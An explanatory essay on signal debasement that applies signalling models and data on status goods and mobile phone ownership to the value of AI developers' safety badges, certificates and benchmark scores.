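# Signal debasement: from status symbols to AI safety badges and benchmark scores

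## What a badge or status symbol tells an observer

Signal debasement happens when a visible sign of a hidden quality loses its value as evidence because people who lack the quality start to display the sign too. Owning a mobile phone was once evidence of wealth, but it now indicates very little because cheap phones are everywhere. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now display signs such as certificates, published safety policies, reports from outside testers and scores on standard tests. Customers, investors and governments have to decide how much to trust these signs. The question is whether they lose their value in the same way that status symbols do.

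People rely on badges and status symbols because they can't directly observe much of what they want to know about one another. *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011), a draft book chapter on signalling theory, gives the examples of an employer who must choose a candidate before seeing any work and a bird that would like to know whether a butterfly is poisonous before biting it. Both must judge by something visible, called a *marker*, which can be a possession, a badge, a certificate, a published policy or a score. The hidden quality behind it, such as wealth, ability or care about safety, is the holder's *type*. A status symbol is a marker of social standing. The sociologist Erving Goffman described status symbols as the cues people use to decide what status to impute to someone and how to treat them.

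A marker is useful only so far as people who have the quality carry it more often than people who lack it. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference by dividing the share of people with the quality who carry the marker by the share of people without the quality who carry it. A ratio of 9 means the marker is nine times as common among people with the quality, while a ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both groups, so an observer learns nothing from seeing it. In one of Donath's examples, lifting a 200-pound weight is close to proof of strength because no weak person can do it. In another, a wedding ring is good evidence of marriage but not proof, because an unmarried woman can wear one to keep unwanted attention away. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the founding model of signaling in economics, likewise treats an employer's beliefs as probabilities that depend on what the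 employer can see.

People who lack a quality can acquire its marker in two ways. In *diffusion*, the genuine article becomes cheaper or easier to obtain. Donath recounts that shop-bought shoes marked out the upper class until changes in manufacturing allowed the poor to afford them. In *counterfeiting*, someone shows the marker without meeting the conditions it is supposed to certify, as with a ring set with cubic zirconia instead of diamond. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft, gives the example of a winter tan, which was fairly reliable evidence of money and leisure when getting one required travelling somewhere warm. Tanning parlours then sold the same tan to people with far less of either. The tan is real even though its owner took no holiday, so whether it counts as a fake depends on what one takes a tan to certify.

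*Signal debasement* is the fall of the likelihood ratio towards 1 as those who lack the quality acquire the marker, either by counterfeiting it or because it has become easy to earn. The cause matters to anyone who wants to stop the fall, because inspection and punishment can deter counterfeiters but don't make a badge harder to earn.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of AI developers are careful about safety and 70% are careless, and that a customer cannot tell which are which. If 90% of the careful developers and 10% of the careless ones hold a badge, then out of 1,000 developers, 270 careful and 70 careless ones hold it. The probability that a given badge-holder is careful is therefore 270/340, or 79%.

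That calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds it is very short:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that a developer is careful start at 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 27 to 7, which is again a probability of 79%.

If the badge spreads until 60% of the careless have it, while the careful hold it as often as before, the likelihood ratio drops to 90/60, or 1.5. There are still 270 careful holders but now 420 careless ones, so the probability that a holder is careful falls to 39%. If 90% of the careless get the badge, the ratio is 1 and the probability is 30%, the same as the customer's estimate before seeing the badge.

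| Careful developers in the population | Careful ones with badge | Careless ones with badge | All developers with badge | Likelihood ratio | Chance a holder is careful | Chance a non-holder is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 69% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% | 9 | 99% | 50% |

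The last column shows that a missing badge is evidence too. At the start, only 5% of developers without a badge are careful. That figure rises to about 10% when 60% of careless developers hold the badge, and to 30% when 90% do. As the badge is debased, having it becomes weak evidence of care sooner than lacking it becomes weak evidence of carelessness. In the second row, seeing the badge multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only 1.5, but finding it absent divides them by 4, because 10% of careful developers lack it, compared with 40% of careless ones.

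Similarly, Donath observes that in circles where cosmetic surgery has become ubiquitous, a youthful look is no longer much evidence of youth, but wrinkles have become evidence of lower economic status as well as of age. People can therefore face more pressure to acquire a marker even as it becomes weaker evidence in their favor.

The fourth row changes the population instead of the badge. Here 90% of developers are careful, and the badge has its original rates, with 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones holding it. As a result, 82% of all developers hold the badge, more than in the second row, yet its likelihood ratio is still 9. A developer with the badge has a 99% chance of being careful, and one without it has a 50% chance, compared with 90% for the population as a whole. A marker can therefore be common without being debased, as long as it stays rare among those who lack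 the quality.

The fourth row also shows how the likelihood ratio differs from *informativeness*, which is how far seeing the marker, or seeing that it is missing, should move an observer's belief. The ratio is the same in the first and fourth rows, but the badge moves the customer from 30% to 79% in the first and only from 90% to 99% in the fourth, because the customer in the fourth row was already nearly sure. A missing badge would move that customer further, from 90% down to 50%.

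How low the ratio can fall before observers stop using a marker depends on how much a mistake would harm them. Donath points out that people go on accepting "you look great", though it is often untrue, because believing it does little harm. In a chat group for teenagers, even a low rate of adults posing as adolescents does damage. In the example, suppose a customer will buy only from a developer with at least an even chance of being careful. That customer buys from badge-holders in the first row and from nobody in the second. A ratio of 1.5 still provides some information, but not enough to change this customer's decision.

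In Donath's account, receivers who have learned to distrust a signal ignore it even when it is true, so honest signallers also lose the benefit and eventually give the signal up or look for another. Their departure can push the ratio below 1. Suppose that 60% of careless developers hold the badge but only 30% of careful ones still do, the rest having dropped it for something better. The ratio is then 0.5 and a holder has an 18% probability of being careful, so having the badge counts against a developer.

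### Rank and absolute properties

So far the arithmetic treats a handbag and a safety certificate alike. They differ in what it would mean for everyone to have one.

Economists call a good *positional* when people value it because others have less of it or none. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, illustrates this with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than the neighbours'. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most choose the four weeks. These choices suggest that housing is much more positional than holiday time, and Frank's claim is only about this difference in degree.

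Frank compares spending on positional goods to an arms race, in which each country buys weapons to get ahead of the other and neither ends up safer. Buying status symbols is much like this. People want them as evidence that they rank above others, which not everyone can do. If everyone has one, it no longer provides that evidence, even if every one is genuine and every owner can afford it.

*Hard Times for the Status-Minded*, an essay in Time from the early 1980s, satirizes the result. In its examples, someone who orders Gucci loafers may find the delivery boy wearing them too, and a Cadillac shows only that its owner might pull in at the next Burger King. The essay is satire, not measurement, but one of the causes it proposes is that years of prosperity had given middle-class people the stereos and colour televisions that only the well-off could afford before. Those owners really were better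 off than they had been, so a television still accurately indicated what a household could afford, even though it no longer indicated rank.

A safety badge matters for what it reports about the holder's level of safety, rather than the holder's rank. A passenger wants brakes that work, and loses nothing if the car in the next lane has good brakes as well. Some survey evidence supports this view. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) report, in a passage quoted in the blog post Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, that in a random sample of Swedes income and cars were on average highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. The respondents were asked about their own cars, not about badges on companies, so applying the result to AI is an inference, though it seems a safe one. A safety badge is meant to show that a developer meets some standard of care. If every developer met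 the standard and truthfully held the badge, it would no longer rank anyone, but a public that wanted careful developers, and not merely a way to pick out the most careful, would have what it wanted.

A badge can be positional for the developer that holds it and absolute for the public. A developer that hopes to win customers with its badge won't win them from a rival that has the same one. But if the badge stops setting the developer apart, that alone isn't evidence that what it certifies is no longer true.

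An observer cannot tell whether a badge is being debased from how many developers hold it or how fast it is spreading. If 90% of developers in an industry hold the badge, the industry could be the one in the third row of the table, where only 30% of developers are careful and the badge is worthless. It could also be one where every developer is careful and one in ten has not yet applied. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs other evidence about type, such as accident records, inspections or the later conduct of holders and non-holders.

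### The markers that AI developers display

Markers differ in what stops unqualified people from getting them. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) divides signals into *assessment signals*, which a person can produce only by having the quality, and *conventional signals*, which are linked to the quality only by custom. Lifting a heavy weight is an assessment signal of strength. A siren on a car is a conventional signal because anyone can buy one, and it is good evidence of an official vehicle only because the law punishes unauthorized use. Markers in AI fall at different points between these two types.

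*Benchmark scores* are results on a fixed set of questions or tasks, which developers publish so that others can compare their models. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at mathematics or programming, and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A model can get a high score without the skill being tested, even though the score looks like an assessment signal. Donath repeats two biologists' joke about tigers, which mark their territory by scratching trees. The height of the scratches is good evidence of a tiger's size until small tigers learn to stand on boxes. Benchmark scores can be raised in a similar way by *contamination*, the presence of the test questions or close variants in a model's training data. Scores can also stop being useful for ranking because of *saturation*, when a test no longer reliably tells the best models apart, which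 may happen even if no score is inflated.

A *management certificate* is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation runs its AI work according to a published standard, of which ISO 42001 is the main example. The auditor looks at how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. Each certificate's *scope* states what the auditor examined, and the certificate is not evidence about anything outside that scope.

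A *safety framework* is a policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing a framework is much easier than carrying it out. This makes it close to a conventional signal, and its value as evidence depends largely on whether anyone can check that the developer follows it and penalize a breach.

*Outside assessments* are tests of a model, or reviews of a developer's practices, by people the developer does not employ. Their value depends on how much the assessors can see, who pays them, and whether they are allowed to publish findings the developer dislikes.

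## Formal models of copying and falling cost

A marker remains good evidence of a quality only while something stops people who lack that quality from displaying it. Goffman's 1951 paper "Symbols of Class Status" listed the obstacles that protect symbols of social class. Economists later built mathematical models of some of these obstacles, mostly those that work through cost. The models give exact conditions under which a marker stops working and describe what people who have the quality will do once it does.

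### What stops people from misusing a symbol

Goffman wrote an early version of the paper as coursework at the University of Chicago in 1948. In *Goffman, Simmel, and Chicago*, Helle (2014) quotes a warning from it that people could always start using a symbol "in a fraudulent way". Helle also quotes a passage on the newly rich, whose rise can cause a "devaluation of costly symbols" in the eyes of other groups.

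The law does not usually punish people for dressing above their class. They "commit a presumption, not a crime", as Goffman put it (quoted in Smith's *Erving Goffman*, 2006). Even so, false claims to class are not common enough to make the symbols useless. In *社会階級論の磁場の中のゴフマン社会学*, a Japanese study of Goffman's early work, Usui (薄井, 2012) argues that Goffman's 1951 paper is mainly about why misrepresentation is difficult, and that commentators who treat it as an essay on fraud have read it one-sidedly. In this account, every class symbol has at least one built-in limit on misuse. Goffman called these limits "restrictive devices" and described six kinds.

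| Restriction | What stops a person who lacks the standing | Does a lower price weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Conscience, or unease at using a higher class's things | No |
| Intrinsic | Showing the symbol uses the very thing it stands for, as lavish spending uses wealth | Yes |
| Natural | The object is scarce | Yes, if the price fell because supply grew |
| Cultivation | The skill takes long unpaid practice, as golf does | Only if learning also takes less time |
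| Socialization | Manners, accent and vocabulary come from growing up in a class | No |
| Organic | The body carries traces of how a person has lived | Rarely |

Intrinsic and natural restrictions depend on how much money the symbol costs, and cultivation depends on how much time it takes. The other three depend mainly on upbringing, conscience or the body. The division isn't perfectly clean. A winter tan, for example, is a bodily trace, but tanning parlours learned to sell it. Still, the division helps to explain why Sassatelli (2022), in *Steccati e strategie*, describes symbols that rest on money alone as weak and contested in Goffman's account. Smith notes that restrictions also tend to work in clusters, so observers can check one symbol against another. For example, they may notice that someone who can suddenly afford the right coat still has the wrong accent.

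Class symbols nevertheless move between classes. Sassatelli lists social mobility, adoption by lower classes and wear among the causes, along with the work of "curators", who define and maintain the symbols for a living. The symbols move with a delay. People who have just become rich have not yet mastered them, and people who have just lost their money still have them, so for a time neither group's symbols match its wealth.

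Much of this protection requires observers to meet the person. Usui points out that small details of behaviour work best as evidence in face-to-face contact, when the other party is off guard. A customer who reads a certificate on a company's website sees no comparable details. Badges for organisations therefore probably depend more than class symbols do on what the badge costs and on what happens to those who fake it.

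### What happens when copying becomes cheaper

The simplest model of cost is in Spence's 1973 paper on hiring. One group of workers produces 1 unit of value for an employer and another group produces 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Workers can buy schooling, which costs the low-productivity group 1 per unit and the high-productivity group 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. In the example, schooling does not raise anyone's productivity.

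Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** units of schooling is a high type. The employer pays such workers 2 and pays everyone else 1. Nobody gains from schooling that falls short of *y\** or goes past it, so each worker chooses either none or exactly *y\**. Two conditions must then hold for the schooling to separate the groups:

low types stay out if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1

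high types enrol if 2 − 0.5*y\** > 1, which means *y\** < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 satisfies both. After hiring, the employer sees how productive the workers are, finds that the belief was correct and keeps paying the same wages. This is an equilibrium in Spence's sense, a set of beliefs that leads people to behave in ways that confirm it.

Now let the low type's cost per unit fall from 1 to *c*, while the high type's cost stays at 0.5. The same reasoning gives a more general condition:

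1/*c* < *y\** < 2

Meeting a requirement of 1.5 costs a low type 1.5*c* and raises the wage by 1. Once *c* falls below 2/3, the cost is less than the wage gain, so the requirement no longer keeps low types out. A higher requirement still can. At *c* = 0.6, for example, a requirement of 1.8 costs a low type 1.08, which exceeds the wage gain, while a high type still benefits from meeting it at a cost of 0.90.

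| Low type's cost per unit | Requirements that separate the groups | Least a high type must spend to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 to 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 to 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 1.82 to 2 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | none | – |

At *c* = 0.5 the two groups have the same unit cost, so any requirement that deters one also deters the other. Raising the requirement therefore helps only while a cost difference remains, and it costs high types more as that difference shrinks. The last column is the high type's unit cost divided by the low type's. If both costs halved, to 0.25 and 0.5, the old requirement of 1.5 would fail, but any requirement between 2 and 4 would work, and high types would need to spend no more than they did originally. Falling costs therefore do lasting damage to a marker only when they narrow the relative gap between the two groups.

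High types may not benefit even from a marker that works. Without schooling, the employer would pay everyone the average. Spence shows that high types can do better than this only if the low types' share of the population exceeds the ratio of the high types' cost to the low types' cost. With the original costs, low types must make up more than half the population, and at *c* = 0.6, more than 83%. Raising the requirement further than necessary wastes resources because it doesn't sort anyone better.

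The old requirement can lose its value gradually. Suppose that half of all workers are low types, the requirement stays at 1.5 and *c* falls to 0.6, so that schooling costs a low type 0.9. As some low types enrol, employers notice that graduates are worth less than 2 on average and cut the graduate wage. Enrolment by low types stops growing when the wage premium reaches 0.9. At that point 90% of graduates are high types, one low type in nine has enrolled, and the likelihood ratio is 9. The ratio falls to about 4.7 at *c* = 0.55 and to 3 at *c* = 0.5. At *c* = 0.5 the premium is 0.75, exactly what schooling costs a high type, so high types would stop enrolling if it fell any further.

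This extension of Spence's example depends on employers learning quickly how good their recruits are. If they keep paying graduates 2, every low type has a reason to enrol. This check on copying may be weak for a safety badge, since serious accidents are rare and a customer may use a careless developer's product for years without finding out.

A requirement can also survive after it has stopped providing any information. If half the workers are low types and employers assume that anyone without schooling is a low type, a graduate earns the average of 1.5 and a non-graduate earns 1. With the original costs, everyone will then meet any requirement below 0.5. Spence calls such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". They can arise even if schooling costs both groups the same. No individual gains by refusing, so a badge's continued popularity is poor evidence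 that it still provides information.

Sometimes the required level of a marker cannot be raised because no suitable higher level exists. If schools sold education only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not keep low types out, and three would cost high types more than they gained. Spence concludes that signalling needs enough levels of the marker within the useful range of cost. A saturated benchmark has run out of levels and is usually replaced with a harder one.

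Spence confined the analysis to markets with many signallers who each appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, which limits how far it applies to AI companies. The leading AI developers are few and deal repeatedly with the same governments and customers, so fear for their reputation could keep some of them honest even when a badge is easy to get.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, applies the same kind of analysis to job applicants who can use AI to write a cover letter. AI saves effort for everyone, but it saves more for weaker applicants, who start using it for less demanding letters. Over some range, a weaker applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a stronger applicant who still writes by hand. A strong applicant may have to write a far more impressive letter to stand out, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. Both groups can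 then submit the same letter even though their costs still differ. This result is more pessimistic than the one in the table above, where a suitable requirement exists as long as costs differ.

In the same model, applicants can also supply evidence that AI is less able to produce for them, such as a supervised work trial, where strong applicants have a larger cost advantage. Enough capacity for such trials rules out the outcome in which everyone looks alike, although some weaker applicants may still pass as strong. But Vaccari finds that a higher minimum capacity for trials sometimes leads the AI provider to stop serving strong applicants and sell to weak ones instead, which leaves employers knowing less.

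### When a fake is worth buying

So far, everyone with the marker has met its requirement. Counterfeiters skip the requirement, so a different calculation applies to them. A person who cares only about average gains and losses will buy a fake if

benefit > price of the fake + chance of detection × penalty

If a fake brings a benefit of 1, costs 0.1 and has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least 0.9/0.05, or 18 times the benefit, to deter the purchase. If the price of the fake doubles to 0.2, the necessary penalty falls only to 16. If the chance of detection doubles to 10% instead, the penalty falls to 9. When fakes are cheap, inspection therefore deters buyers much more than raising the price does.

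With these numbers, taking the badge away may also achieve little alone. Suppose fakers who are caught lose the whole benefit but face no other penalty. At a 5% detection rate, a fake costs 0.1 and brings in 0.95 on average. The issuer would have to catch 90% of fakers before faking stopped being profitable.

Making the genuine badge harder to earn doesn't deter someone who never intended to earn it, and it may encourage faking, because a more exclusive badge is worth more to a faker. The calculation treats the benefit of faking as fixed, but in practice it falls as observers learn that fakes are common.

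### Sellers who debase their own product

In the models above, something outside the market makes the marker cheaper. *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1995) describes a seller who deliberately lowers the marker's price.

The model has two types of people, high and low, and everyone would like to meet high types. People can't see each other's type, but they can see who is wearing the latest design. Each person meets someone at random from their own group, either those who wear the design or those who don't. The design has no other use. A single designer sells it. In the working-paper version, *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1993), the designer pays a fixed cost to create a design and can then make copies for free.

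The designer first sets a high price that only high types will pay, because high types value meeting one another more than low types value meeting them. At this stage, anyone wearing the new design is certain to meet a high type.

Clothes last, however, and a customer who already owns the design has no reason to buy it again. To earn more from it, the designer has to cut the price and sell to low types. As they buy it, the design becomes worse evidence of its wearer's type. In a population of 100 with 20 high types, a design that all the high types and 5 low types own gives its wearer an 80% chance of meeting a high type. If everyone owns it, the chance is 20%, the same as if the design didn't exist.

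High types are now willing to pay for a new way to find one another, so the designer spends the fixed cost again and launches another design at a high price. The old one becomes worthless, and the cycle restarts. In the working paper this happens at regular intervals. The old design's price falls to zero because of the assumptions that the designer can promote only the newest design and that nobody values a design unless promotion leads others to adopt it too.

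Pesendorfer identifies conditions under which a ban on fashion would make every consumer better off, including the high types. High types get better company for a while but have to keep paying for it, while low types either pay too or mostly meet each other. Competition between designers doesn't necessarily help consumers, since it may lead to higher prices than a monopoly would charge and less frequent changes of fashion.

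Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, attacked nearly every part of this model. People in the model have no memory and must accept whomever they meet, whereas real people remember who others are and choose their company. High types in the model pay more for a design when more high types wear it, but a fashionable guest who finds someone else in the same dress is usually annoyed. The critics also doubt that any designer has the necessary monopoly, because competitors have sketches and photographs of a new design within a day of its first showing. Even in the eighteenth century, a wooden doll in the season's Paris fashions was sent each year to cities as distant as St Petersburg and Boston, where dressmakers copied the clothes. Coelho had run a jeans company that closed because its cheap zips split, and the critics think buyers of expensive clothes are paying for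 fabric, construction and a maker's reputation.

Coelho and colleagues also found that the model can have more than one outcome at the same price, because a design is worth buying only if others buy it. Every high type might buy it, or nobody might. Price alone therefore can't explain why one design becomes a marker and another doesn't.

Pesendorfer (2004), *Response to "Fashion Cycles in Economics"*, argued in defence that the core mechanism is simple. A fashion good works as a signal while its price is high, but producers cut the price to reach more buyers, which degrades the signal and leaves room for a new one. The critics' reply, Coelho, Klein and McClure (2005), *Rejoinder to Pesendorfer*, alleged serious flaws in that defence. Pesendorfer (2005), *Second Reply to Coelho, Klein, and McClure*, closed the exchange by accusing them of attacking "innocent simplifying assumptions" without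 asking whether different ones would change the results.

That answer is fair for some of the objections. A model with five types of people instead of two could easily produce the same cycle. The answer is less convincing about copying. If rivals can reproduce a design within days, imitation destroys the marker's value, and the original designer doesn't control how fast its price falls. A cycle of spread and replacement might still follow, but for a different reason. Memory also matters, because people who already know one another's type don't need a marker. The model is most plausible where observers know little about each holder and one issuer controls the marker. A certifier whose income depends on the number of certificates it sells fits this description better than a fashion house, though this is an analogy and neither side of the dispute discussed certificates.

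### How people with the quality respond

People who have the quality may drop a debased marker. Some avoid even a marker that still works, because displaying it would associate them with people of middling quality. This is *countersignalling*, which the economists Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To modelled in 2002. Countersignalling requires three levels of quality and observers who have another source of information.

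Suppose that low, medium and high types are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an employer, who also reads a reference for each of them. High types always get a good reference, low types always get a bad one, and medium types get a good one 30% of the time. A badge costs medium and high types 0.2 and low types 1.2. If only medium types take the badge, the employer values a badge-holder at 2, a non-holder with a good reference at 3 and a non-holder with a bad reference at 1. No type then gains by switching. Medium types get 1.8 with the badge, after its cost, and would get 1.6 on average without it. High types get 3 without the badge and would get 1.8 with it, while low types get 1 without it and would get 0.8 with it.

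In this example the badge is good evidence that someone is not a high type, yet nobody has faked it and its price hasn't fallen. An observer who saw the best people without badges might wrongly conclude that the badge had been debased. Whether high types go without it depends on how much else observers know. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) adds employers with direct but imperfect information to the schooling model, and some high-type workers then skip the schooling. By the same logic, a developer with a long public record might do without a certificate that an unknown rival needs. If customers have no other information, they can't tell an excellent developer without the certificate from a bad one.

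The opposite response is to display more. *A theory of maximalist luxury* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models rich and poor consumers who buy luxury goods only to be taken for rich, which is worth 1 if others are certain of it. Fakes are free and look identical to the real thing, but they take effort to find because counterfeit sellers are small and scattered and each stock only a few items. The brand's own shop sells the whole range, so buying ten genuine items takes no more effort than buying one, while each fake takes a further effort *b*.

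Without fakes, one expensive bag is enough to separate the rich from the poor. With fakes, a poor consumer can copy *k* items for an effort of *bk*, and copying is worthwhile unless that effort reaches 1. If *b* is 0.2, the rich have to display five items. If, in addition, a fifth of consumers are rich, the rich have 0.4 to spend, the poor have 0.2, and a visit to the genuine shop takes an effort of 0.4, then by Liu and colleagues' formulas a rich consumer buys five items at 0.08 each instead of the single item at 0.4 they would buy without fakes, and spends the same in total.

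This response is also limited by the number of items the brand makes. If fakes become easier to find and *b* falls to 0.1, the rich need ten items. If the brand makes only ten, the rich can't stand out once *b* falls any further. Counterfeits thus reduce the range of conditions in which the rich can be told apart from the poor. In some cases, the brand earns most by selling to both groups and no longer setting the rich apart, with the poor wearing a mix of real and fake items. It can even earn more than it would without counterfeits. A brand's healthy profits are therefore weak evidence that its products still identify the rich.

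Liu and colleagues point to China, which accounted for more than half of the world's growth in luxury spending between 2012 and 2018 despite widespread counterfeiting. This is consistent with their model, but rising incomes could explain it just as well. A better test would follow the same consumers or brands before and after fakes arrived.

### Predictions to test

Each prediction below comes from one or more of these models and could be wrong for a particular marker.

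1. **Relative cost.** A marker loses value when it becomes cheaper for people who lack the quality, relative to those who have it. If the cost falls in the same proportion for both groups, a higher requirement should fully restore the marker.

2. **Raising the bar.** A stricter requirement should reduce the number of holders and increase their average quality, as long as a cost difference remains. eBay's stricter seller badge is a case of this kind. If the cost difference has gone, the stricter badge will have fewer holders who are no better than before.

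3. **Detection.** Counterfeiting should fall when inspections or penalties increase. It should not fall merely because the genuine marker has become harder to earn.

4. **Learning.** The advantage of having a marker should shrink as unqualified people acquire it, and should shrink faster where observers soon find out what holders are really like. Where they seldom find out, holders may keep their advantage long after the marker has lost its value as evidence.

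5. **Survival.** People may go on acquiring a marker that provides no information, because observers penalize anyone without it. The marker would then be nearly universal, and holders would perform no better than the few non-holders.

6. **Replacement.** If the issuer earns more by admitting more people, it should lower the price or the standard over time and then introduce a new premium marker. The holders with the most of the quality should be the first to move to the new one.

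7. **Countersignalling.** Where observers have good independent information, the best candidates should be less likely than middling ones to display the marker. Where observers have no such information, this pattern should not appear.

8. **More and harder markers.** When fakes of a single marker spread, people who have the quality should display more markers or move to features that are harder to copy. Data on Chinese shoe companies before and after counterfeiters entered their market offer a test. If the genuine producers changed nothing and buyers could still tell their products apart, the prediction would be wrong.

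## Mobile phones and counterfeit luxury goods

Consumer goods are useful for testing these predictions because surveys record ownership and companies record sales. Mobile phones mainly illustrate diffusion, since the real product became cheap, while branded shoes and handbags mainly illustrate counterfeiting.

### Phones on display

In the late 1990s John Lycett and Robin Dunbar, researchers at the University of Liverpool, spent four months observing customers in an upmarket Liverpool pub popular with single professionals. Men made up 54% of the customers, according to The Irish Times, and 32% of the men displayed a phone, compared with 13% of the women. Men tended to put their phones on the bar or table as soon as they sat down, while women mostly left theirs in a bag until they received a call or wanted to make one.

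Men displayed phones more in groups with more men, but the number of women in the group made no difference. Lycett and Dunbar found that the share of available phones on display also rose with the number of men, so the increase wasn't simply due to there being more phones in the group. Nor were the men just making more calls. The researchers compared the pub to a lek, a gathering where male animals display themselves to visiting females, and suggested that men used phones as evidence of wealth and status when they had more rivals.

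Other explanations are possible. A large group of men may be colleagues who came straight from work, or one man may put his phone on the table because a friend has. The researchers observed who displayed a phone, but not whether those men were richer than the others or whether anyone was impressed, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their counts. The study also covers only one period. It suggests that men showed off phones while phones were still fairly uncommon, but it can't show that phones later lost value as evidence.

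Lycett told The Irish Times that the idea came from newspaper reports that many nightclub customers in South America were carrying fake phones. British shops also sold imitations, some of which rang and lit up. These reports don't establish how common dummy phones were. Still, people have little reason to carry a phone that can't make calls unless others treat phones as evidence of something. Once real phones are cheap, there is no reason to carry a dummy, so the spread of real phones can put counterfeiters out of business.

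### How well a phone predicts income

Ownership was already growing fast in Britain. Marketing Week's *Mobile sector moves on up* (1997) reported a survey in which 13% of people over 15 had a phone mainly for their own use, and professionals made up nearly two-thirds of those users. Marketing Week's *Mobile Phones* (1999) put the share of main users at 16% in 1998 and 29% a year later. By then 46% of managers and professionals had their own phone, compared with about a third of other workers. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, so even around the time of the pub study, owning a phone was weak evidence that a worker was a manager or professional.

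*Measures of a Knowledge-based Economy and Society, Australia, 2003* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2003) reports that 17% of Australian households with incomes below A$25,000 had a mobile phone in 1998, compared with 61% of those with incomes of A$50,000 to A$74,999. Four years later the shares were 44% and 88%, so phones had gone from being 3.6 times as common in the richer group to twice as common.

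The likelihood ratio of owning a phone leaves out the evidence from not owning one. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, used a measure that combines the two. They calculated how often someone could correctly guess whether a person was rich or poor from one fact, such as whether the person owned a dishwasher. Using a large American consumer survey, they counted people as rich if their household income was in the top quarter and poor if it was in the bottom quarter, ranking each household only against others of the same type, such as couples with children. They used equal numbers of rich and poor people, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

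Suppose that 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor own some product. Someone who guesses that every owner is rich and every non-owner is poor will be right about 60% of the rich and 80% of the poor, or 70% of people overall. In general,

share of correct guesses = 50% + half the gap in ownership between rich and poor

The table applies this formula to the Australian figures and to American ones from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). The American rows compare adults with household incomes below $30,000 and those with household incomes of at least $100,000, so they are not directly comparable with the Australian rows.

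| Marker | Poorer group with one | Richer group with one | Having one multiplies the odds of being in the richer group by | Lacking one divides those odds by | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone, Australia, 1998 | 17% | 61% | 3.6 | 2.1 | 72% |
| Mobile phone, Australia, 2000 | 30% | 76% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 73% |
| Mobile phone, Australia, 2002 | 44% | 88% | 2.0 | 4.7 | 72% |
| Any mobile phone, US, 2026 | 94% | 99% | 1.05 | about 6 | 53% |
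| Smartphone, US, 2026 | 80% | 98% | 1.2 | about 10 | 59% |

Between 1998 and 2002, owning a mobile phone became much weaker evidence of a high income in Australia. Lacking one became stronger evidence of a low income, because most of the richer households without a phone in 1998 had bought one by 2002. As a result, someone guessing households' incomes from phone ownership would have done just as well in 2002 as in 1998. A marker's absence can become more informative as its presence becomes less so when both groups are still acquiring it. The safety badge in the earlier example behaved differently because only careless developers were still acquiring it.

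In the United States in 2026, having a mobile phone was almost no evidence of a high income. Lacking a smartphone was still strong evidence of a low income, but it identified few poor people, since 80% of the poorest group had one. Lacking one was also partly evidence of age, since 79% of people aged 65 and over had a smartphone, compared with 97% of those under 30.

### The iPhone and the dishwasher

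Owning a particular model of phone can indicate income even when owning a phone of any kind does not. Bertrand and Kamenica found that knowing whether someone owned an iPhone in 2016 allowed a correct guess about their income 69.8% of the time, which implies that ownership rates among rich and poor differed by about 40 percentage points. No other brand did as well in any year from 1992 to 2016. But 95% of American adults owned some kind of mobile phone by November 2016, according to Pew Research Center, so general phone ownership was too common to produce a gap near 40 points.

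The iPhone was the best predictor among brands, but other items in the survey did better. Travel within the continental United States gave 71.6% correct guesses in 2016, and owning a valid passport gave 70.7%. A built-in dishwasher, at 69.9%, was practically level with the iPhone, at 69.8%. The iPhone's accuracy doesn't determine its likelihood ratio. Ownership rates of 60% and 20% would produce almost the same accuracy as rates of 80% and 40%, but the ratio would be 3 in the first case and 2 in the second.

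Kodak film was the best brand predictor of a high income in 1992, at 62.8%, and Grey Poupon mustard scored 61.5%. Neither was in the top ten in 2004, when the tenth brand scored 58.3%, so both must have fallen below that level unless the survey had stopped asking about them. Almost anyone could afford Grey Poupon, although its television advertisements showed passengers in Rolls-Royces asking each other for it.

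However, a product can leave the list without becoming a worse predictor. A telephone answering machine scored 66.7% in 1992 but would have needed 68.9% to make the top ten in 2004. Even with the same score, it would have dropped out because other products had overtaken it.

Although the individual goods that best indicated income changed, the whole set of products and brands identified a person's income group 85% to 89% of the time throughout the period, with no trend. New markers seem to have replaced old ones about as fast as the old ones weakened. This fits the prediction that people with a quality switch to new signals of it, but it doesn't show that they switched because the old markers had weakened. Richer people may simply have had the money to buy new products first.

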